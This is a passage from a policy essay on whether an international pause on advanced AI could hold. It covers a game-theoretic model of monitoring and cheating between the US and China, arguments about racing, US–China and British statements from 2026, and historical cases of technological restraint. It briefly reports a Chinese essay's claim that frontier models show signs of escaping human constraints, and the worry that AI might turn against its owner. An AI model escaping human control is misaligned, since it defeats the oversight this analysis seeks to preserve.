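The payoffs depend on the chance of survival, the value of controlling advanced AI, and the drawbacks of each choice. For example, Gan values survival at 1 and control at 4, and assumes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe when both countries pause. If the countries would share control equally and pausing lowers each one's payoff by 0.2, a mutual pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each.

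Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing its research regardless of what the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 1.0. Monitoring can change this. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts its own research and both get 1.0. If they don't, the cheater gets 3.2. If the probability of being caught in time is *q*, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*q*, which is no better than complying once *q* reaches 32 percent.

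Inspectors have to catch the cheater before it overtakes the other country. If they would find a breach at a rate of *m* a month and have *w* months to do it, their chance of success is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant. A 32 percent chance requires *m* × *w* to be 0.383, so halving the available time doubles the monitoring needed. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*. Since a mutual pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056. The agreement therefore works only while inspectors have at least

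0.383 ÷ 0.056 = 6.9 months.

But this time shrinks during the pause. Chips continue to accumulate, so a country that starts cheating later can do its secret research faster.

| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
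| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

In month 18.9 of the planned 36-month pause, the time a cheater would need to catch up with the leader falls below 6.9 months. After that, at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

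The decimals make these dates look much more certain than they are. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values of survival and control, and tests what happens when the other assumptions change.

| Assumption changed | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart its research | Month 10.9 |
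| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | Month 25.5 |
| The leader could also cheat, and its secret research speeds up as compute grows | Month 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | It never starts |

The threat to restart is another weak point. In the game, a race has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, but in Gan's wider scenario the chance is 80 percent. At 80 percent, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting, so it couldn't credibly threaten to restart. Safety research would make the threat credible after about 6.1 months, and cooperation would then last only until month 10.4.

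Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking a leader that has paused. But in the same model, the leader restarts after the planned 36 months and still finishes first, in month 39.6. If finishing first is what matters, the follower has little reason to cheat. The model's monitoring costs also include only money and staff. They omit a risk raised in research Gan cites, which suggests that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can threaten a country's security.

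The reasoning behind the clock is more convincing than the dates. The ability to break out can grow unseen while the visible lead stays the same. That is a good reason to limit chip production during a long pause, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow. The AI Futures Project wants a five-year pause, longer than any agreement in the table. Such a pause would need slower chip growth, cheaper inspections or both.

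### How large the gaps are

The measured gap between leaders and followers is at most about the size Gan assumes. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Amodei estimates that America leads China by six to twelve months.

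If the lead is only three months and the share of diffusion is the same, the simple formula gives a catch-up time of six months, which is less than the 6.9 months the agreement requires at the start. But Raschka compared publicly available models, and the leading American companies have much stronger ones that they haven't released. The gap that matters for a pause is between each side's best models, and outsiders can't measure it.

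The gap in compute looks much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

A large compute gap helps an agreement because a cheater with few chips advances slowly. The gap in Gan's model is even larger than the 7 percent in that comparison suggests, since the follower's own research is equivalent to what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce. If the 7 percent held for the two countries' research as a whole, and the follower were still six months behind, it would catch up in about nine months instead of 12, and cooperation would end in about month 8. One pair of data centres can't establish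 the national ratio, but the calculation shows why export controls on chips matter to people who want a treaty as well as to people who want to win.

### Is racing in a country's own interest?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a country should want to win the race to AGI. The argument for racing assumes that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country. They begin with payoffs based on this assumption and revise them in two steps.

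| Payoff to one country | Neither races | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the view that favours racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After also doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Better alignment research wouldn't prevent all the dangers of an AI race. A country that fears domination might attack first, and AI that can locate nuclear submarines could make nuclear deterrence less stable.

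Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that one country would gain a decisive advantage, because it might need to be far ahead to dominate the others. Rivals can prevent such a lead by stealing a model's weights, training their own models on its answers, or sabotaging data centres. Rapid self-improvement by AI might give one country a larger lead, but it would also increase the chance that nobody controlled the result.

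In the last row, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. If the rival races, racing is still better, since it yields 1 instead of 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a country's rival more likely to race too.

The revised payoffs in the middle row make cheating about as tempting as Gan's numbers do. With those in the last row, cheating is no better than complying, so countries would not need monitoring to deter it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on their exact numbers, but the same holds whenever racing alone is worth no more than a mutual pause. How hard it is to keep an agreement therefore depends largely on whether a modest lead is decisive, which nobody knows, though governments may act on the fear that it is.

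Their evidence that no race was under way in 2025 is also weaker now. They pointed out that governments were investing little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models were open-weight. China still publishes the weights of some of its best models, which would be odd if it were seeking a secret advantage. But President Trump now says that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's article on *Pacing the Frontier*.

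They consider two alternatives, deterrence and cooperation. Under a deterrence plan called mutual assured AI malfunction, countries would threaten to sabotage or attack any project that neared superintelligence. This might delay superintelligence, but a threat to bomb data centres could start a larger war, and it wouldn't stop better methods from spreading. They prefer cooperation with verification and strong penalties, though cooperation would still have to meet conditions like Gan's.

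### What governments said in autumn 2026

China's first response to the companies' calls for a slower pace was hostile. In September, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. Guo was responding to an essay in which Amodei called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world and proposed keeping China behind, so his criticism doesn't mean that China would reject a mutual slowdown.

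Chinese officials also worry about losing control of AI. In November 2026, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The essay makes it harder to argue that China's leaders have never considered the danger, but it doesn't commit them to anything.

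At the White House on 24 September, President Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two did agree to set up a channel for AI safety and to call the technology "super intelligence". The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

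The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Even if both countries keep to it, it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

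Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must urgently accept that humans should always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham hopes to reach a deal in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of major economies. The proposed Manchester Compact would ask for incident reports, independent safety checks and ways for people to step in, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute gave a reason to act quickly, saying that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

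| Step | What supports it | Does it limit the pace of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and safety channel | A White House announcement | No |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's spoken account | No |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI | A remark by Trump after Shenzhen, without details | Unknown |
| Keeping AI "always under human control" | China's account of the Shenzhen talks | Not by itself |
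| Manchester Compact | A published British proposal for 2027 | Not directly |

A channel for reporting incidents could still be useful, because countries that exchange honest warnings may come to trust each other with larger commitments. But it relies on each government to report its own failures, whereas a mutual pause needs inspectors who can find what a government wants to hide. The independent checks in Burnham's proposal come closest to such inspections, if the United States and China are willing to let the inspectors in.

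## What past restraint of technologies shows

People who doubt that anyone can hold back AI often make the literally false claim that nobody has ever held back a useful technology. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, lists technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, weather control for use in war, and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

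Some of these cases are weak evidence of restraint. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were expensive as well as risky, and may have been abandoned because of the cost alone. Maas concedes that motives are hard to separate, but in a few cases he finds that people held back because of the risks, a treaty or public pressure. Restraint can also be accidental. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Similar doubts among investors could slow AI too.

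AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, is stricter about what counts. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three of them:

- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet artificially could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. Climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the research.
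- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- **Human challenge trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner and saved thousands of lives. Ethics boards rarely allow such trials.

These cases show that restraint is possible, even when it does more harm than good. But AI Impacts' main doubt about them is that it is unclear who would have collected the gains. Pfizer could not have charged for most of the value of an earlier vaccine. AI companies sell what they build, so they have a more direct reason to go ahead.

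### Research that scientists agreed to stop

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some worried that bacteria carrying this recombinant DNA might cause cancer or resist antibiotics. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to stop two types of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one type put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that copies itself, and the other combined such DNA with DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists disliked the request, but Berg says in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that everyone complied.

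About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, seven months later and agreed to resume recombinant DNA research under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in July 1976, which are described in the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Riskier experiments required stronger precautions, such as airlocks or bacteria so weak that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress never made the rules law, but the NIH funded the vast majority of the research and could withhold its money. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that even companies that took no NIH money followed the guidelines.

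The feared dangers of recombinant DNA research didn't appear, and the NIH relaxed its rules. By 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught some of them (Berg and Singer, 1995, *The recombinant DNA controversy*).

A research community can stop a line of research, at least briefly. Berg thought the 1974 moratorium worked because the scientists doing the experiments raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before a permanent opposition formed. He doubted that the same method would work for later disputes, which involve more economic self-interest and deeper moral disagreement. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique during the moratorium, so there was already some commercial interest, but no company yet depended on the technique for revenue.

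Virus research provides two more examples. In early 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could help a deadly bird flu spread between mammals. The pause lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. In October 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories, the US government stopped funding work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that agencies could exempt work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

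The second pause lasted just over three years. The NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended it once there was a new process for reviewing proposals. But the pause was never complete. The NIH's director, Francis Collins, said the agency had kept funding some of these experiments, as Scientific American reported in *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The pause also applied only to federal money, so a laboratory with other funding could continue.

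### Human cloning

Scientists reported the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Several people soon announced that they would clone a human, but none produced convincing evidence that they had. Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, finds it odd that nobody seems even to have tried since human cloning became practical.

By Greely's dates, people have known a workable way to clone humans for little more than a decade. Researchers first made cloned human embryos that survived long enough to be useful in 2013, and the first cloned monkeys were born in 2018. Until then, would-be cloners mostly failed because they didn't know how. The period of restraint is therefore shorter than Mechanize's essay on inevitability suggests when it says cloning became feasible a generation ago.

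Law explains only part of the restraint on human cloning. According to older figures cited by Futurism, 46 countries banned all human cloning and another 32 banned only reproductive cloning, which left many countries with no ban. When the United Nations tried to write a treaty, all countries agreed that reproductive cloning should be illegal but disagreed about cloning embryos for research, according to *Variations and voids*. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions (Langlois 2017, *The global governance of human cloning*). A treaty on superintelligence could fail in the same way if it also covered AI that many countries wanted.

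Weak incentives probably did more than the law to prevent human cloning, though Greely calls the absence of attempts "a real mystery". Producing two cloned monkeys took 417 eggs and 63 surrogate mothers, and few people want a clone enough to risk that many failed pregnancies. Scientists who had hoped to use cloned embryos to grow matching tissue for patients found an easier way to make the cells they needed.

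Gene editing offers parents more, and the Chinese scientist He Jiankui did break that taboo. In 2018 he announced the birth of babies from embryos he had edited, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

Physicists tried to hold back nuclear weapons before anyone had built one. After the discovery of fission in 1938, Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their results secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on the lessons of nuclear history for AI. In one, Grace concludes that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best. In another, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, and infers that even very tight security would not keep rival AI teams far behind.

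The spies saved the Soviet Union time, but it still had to find uranium and build a reactor to make plutonium, and it didn't test a bomb until 1949. Later efforts at control therefore concentrated on materials. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled these materials and run all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. According to one study in Hatz's review, it did so because the plan seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

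The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, did better. The same study argues that it became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. Under the treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this combination of treaty and inspectors one of the strongest precedents for limits on AI.

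The nuclear comparison is discouraging for anyone who wants America and China to slow down together. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five powers keep their weapons and mainly restrained everyone else. The Baruch Plan is the closer parallel to a mutual AI pause because it would have restrained the leader, the United States, too, and it failed. China is likely to raise the same objection to Amodei's aim of keeping it behind that the Soviet Union raised to the Baruch Plan.

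The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and now has 188 member states, but it has no system for verifying compliance. Imperiale and Casadevall count it as a success because there has been no documented case since then of one state attacking another with a biological weapon. But the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing. A treaty like this would be inadequate for AI, because a dangerous model could do harm during development, before any government decided to use it.

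### Ozone and encryption

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, useful chemicals for refrigerators and spray cans, but they damaged the ozone layer. Governments agreed to reduce production in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and later agreed to end it. Manufacturers could sell substitutes, and countries in the agreement restricted trade with those outside it. Cheating was also hard to hide. In 2018 air measurements showed that somebody was making one of the banned chemicals again. Scientists traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

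The American attempt to contain strong encryption went much worse. The government treated encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let anyone encrypt their messages, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years but brought no charges. Meanwhile, businesses needed encryption to sell things online. The government lifted most of the export limits in 2000.

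### What goes with success

The table compares the cases. The column on incentives is a rough judgment, since nobody has measured them on a common scale.

| What people restrained | For how long | Who enforced it | Could others see a breach? | Incentive to go ahead | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | 7 months, then strict rules | Scientists, then their main funder | Usually, once scientists published | Scientific credit, little money yet | Safety rules, relaxed as evidence came in |
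| Federal funding of some virus research | 3 years and 2 months | US government | Yes, in grant applications | Moderate | A new review process |
| Human reproductive cloning | Since about 2013 | National laws and medical norms | Only if someone announced it | Weak | Still in force |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Since 1970, with breaches | Inspectors and the great powers | Often, because making the fuel takes large plants | Very strong for some states | Still in force |
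| Biological weapons | Since 1975, with breaches | Each state for itself | Rarely | Moderate | Still in force |
| CFCs | Since the late 1980s | Governments, partly through trade | Yes, in the air | Modest once substitutes existed | Still in force |
| Export of strong encryption | Until 2000 | US government | Yes, but too late to recall the copies | Strong | The government gave up most of it |

Restraint lasted best where the activity was visible, or where few people wanted it badly. Visibility alone wasn't enough. Everyone could see that the encryption software PGP had left the country, but the US government had no way to get it back. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can report a suspicious plant before it has produced enough material for a bomb, which gives other countries time to respond.

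Restraining a technology is also easier if one organisation controls something that all its developers need. The NIH could enforce its guidelines without a law because biologists needed its grants. States that want nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium. Encryption had no equivalent, since anyone with a computer could run it.

Norms helped most when an institution backed them. AI Impacts argues that regulators can hold back even very valuable technologies because they are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. A norm without such an institution can collapse quickly. Geoengineering was close to taboo among climate scientists until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Papers on the subject then increased more than 20-fold in two years.

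### AI research and large training runs

These conditions give different answers for AI research and for large training runs.

| Condition | AI research | Large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Others can see it in time | Mostly not: it can look like ordinary programming | Yes near the frontier: the sites are huge and use a lot of power |
| A few organisations control something it needs | No, except for compute to test ideas at scale | Yes: a handful of companies make the chips |
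| It is hard to copy | No: a method fits in a paper or a conversation | Yes for the run, but not for the finished model |
| Few people want it badly, or there is a good substitute | No | No |
| The people restrained mostly accept the reason | Divided | Divided |

AI research resembles the physicists' secrets because ideas leak out of even well-guarded projects. A training run is more like the production of nuclear fuel, since someone who steals the idea still has to obtain the equipment. Once training ends, the comparison with nuclear fuel no longer holds, and an open-weight model is more like PGP. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that nuclear fission requires rare materials, whereas AI models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights.

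The recombinant DNA moratorium seems to contradict this, because it restrained research itself. Scher and colleagues cite the guidelines that followed it as a precedent for the research limits in their draft treaty. Those guidelines banned some experiments outright, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. But a biologist can usually tell from the ingredients that such an experiment is risky, while a new training method has no comparable signs of risk. Biologists also had a common funder, while AI companies pay for their own research and compete to use the results.

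The difference between research and training could shrink as AI systems, which need chips, do more of the research.

Neither activity meets the condition on incentives, and this is the biggest difference between AI and most of the technologies that were successfully restrained. Maas adds that people more easily abandoned technologies that took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, or that belonged to a single institution. AI earns money at every stage, and several companies are building it. He also mentions public aversion, which has grown for AI since 2022. Most Americans now think its development is too fast.

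### Were the cases picked because they succeeded?

A list of restrained technologies can make restraint look more common than it is, because its compilers were looking for successes. Maas replies that restraint can also look rarer than it is, because people remember the weapons that states built, while the ones they decided against become obscure, and some left no public record. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

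Both biases are real, and nobody knows which is larger. The list still refutes the claim that people can never hold back a useful technology, since a few good counterexamples are enough. But it can't show how often restraint succeeds, which would require a complete set of attempts, including the failures.

Nuclear weapons come closest to providing a base rate for restraint. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Ten countries have built the weapons, including Israel, which doesn't admit to having them, and South Africa, which gave them up. So about 70 percent of the programmes ended without a bomb. That share is much higher than a believer in inevitability would predict, though some of those states had only considered a programme.

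But the states that went ahead include the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Countries that stopped often had a powerful ally to protect them, or wanted the bomb less. So a 70 percent rate among all states is weak evidence of what the two leading AI powers would do.

AI Impacts also asks how many failures of restraint the world can tolerate. Two nuclear power plants are about twice as risky as one, so a rule that prevents most of them removes most of the danger, but a single very powerful AI system might endanger everyone. Suppose five developers could each build one, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. Inspections and penalties would make their decisions depend on one another, which could raise this figure a great deal. But if one breach were fatal, a record of restraint as good as that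 for nuclear weapons would not be enough.

### A bigger prize than any before

Another objection is that no earlier technology promised its owner as much as advanced AI does. Human cloning gives a country no power over its rivals, and the CFCs banned from spray cans had substitutes. If AI could make one state dominant or one company richer than any in history, past success in restraining less tempting technologies may not carry over to AI.

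The restraint people have shown over geoengineering isn't very convincing evidence that they would forgo very large gains from AI, because the gains from cooling the planet would be spread across the world. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison. The United States was the only country that had them for four years, and it offered to give up that monopoly, but on terms the Soviet Union refused. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, the shock of the bomb led powerful people from 1944 to 1951 to take seriously proposals that would normally have seemed naive. An AI disaster might create a similar opportunity, but the nuclear one passed without an agreement.

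A better reply is that the value of winning depends on whether the winner could control what it had built. Unlike a bomb, an AI system might turn against its owner, and a government that believed this would have a selfish reason to wait that it never had with the bomb. A government that thinks its own engineers can keep control has no such reason. The objection is therefore much stronger against restraint by one side than against an agreement that both sides can check.

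### Delay and permanent prevention

Several of these restraints were meant to be temporary, and they ended. Matthew Barnett opposed most forms of AI pause in 2023 because he thought a temporary one might become permanent. The influenza pause supports his concern a little, since it lasted at least four times as long as planned. But in all three research pauses, work resumed within about three years. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that some scientists were ready to restart their experiments when the federal pause ended. Nuclear power fits his worry better. Its costs had been falling as countries built more plants, but from around 1970 regulation and public opposition slowed construction, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to make plants cheaper and safer.

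This record suggests AI could be delayed by months or a few years, though the research pauses faced much weaker commercial pressure than AI does. It supports a longer delay only for something inspectors can find, such as a large training run, and countries have breached even the nuclear treaty.

None of the cases shows that people can prevent a valuable technology forever. Restraint on cloning has faced few serious tests, and the taboo on gene-edited babies is under pressure again. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reports that Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, wants to prove that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. A permanent ban has to withstand every such attempt, including those with better methods and arguments than earlier ones, while a pause on AI would have to hold only until it had served its purpose.
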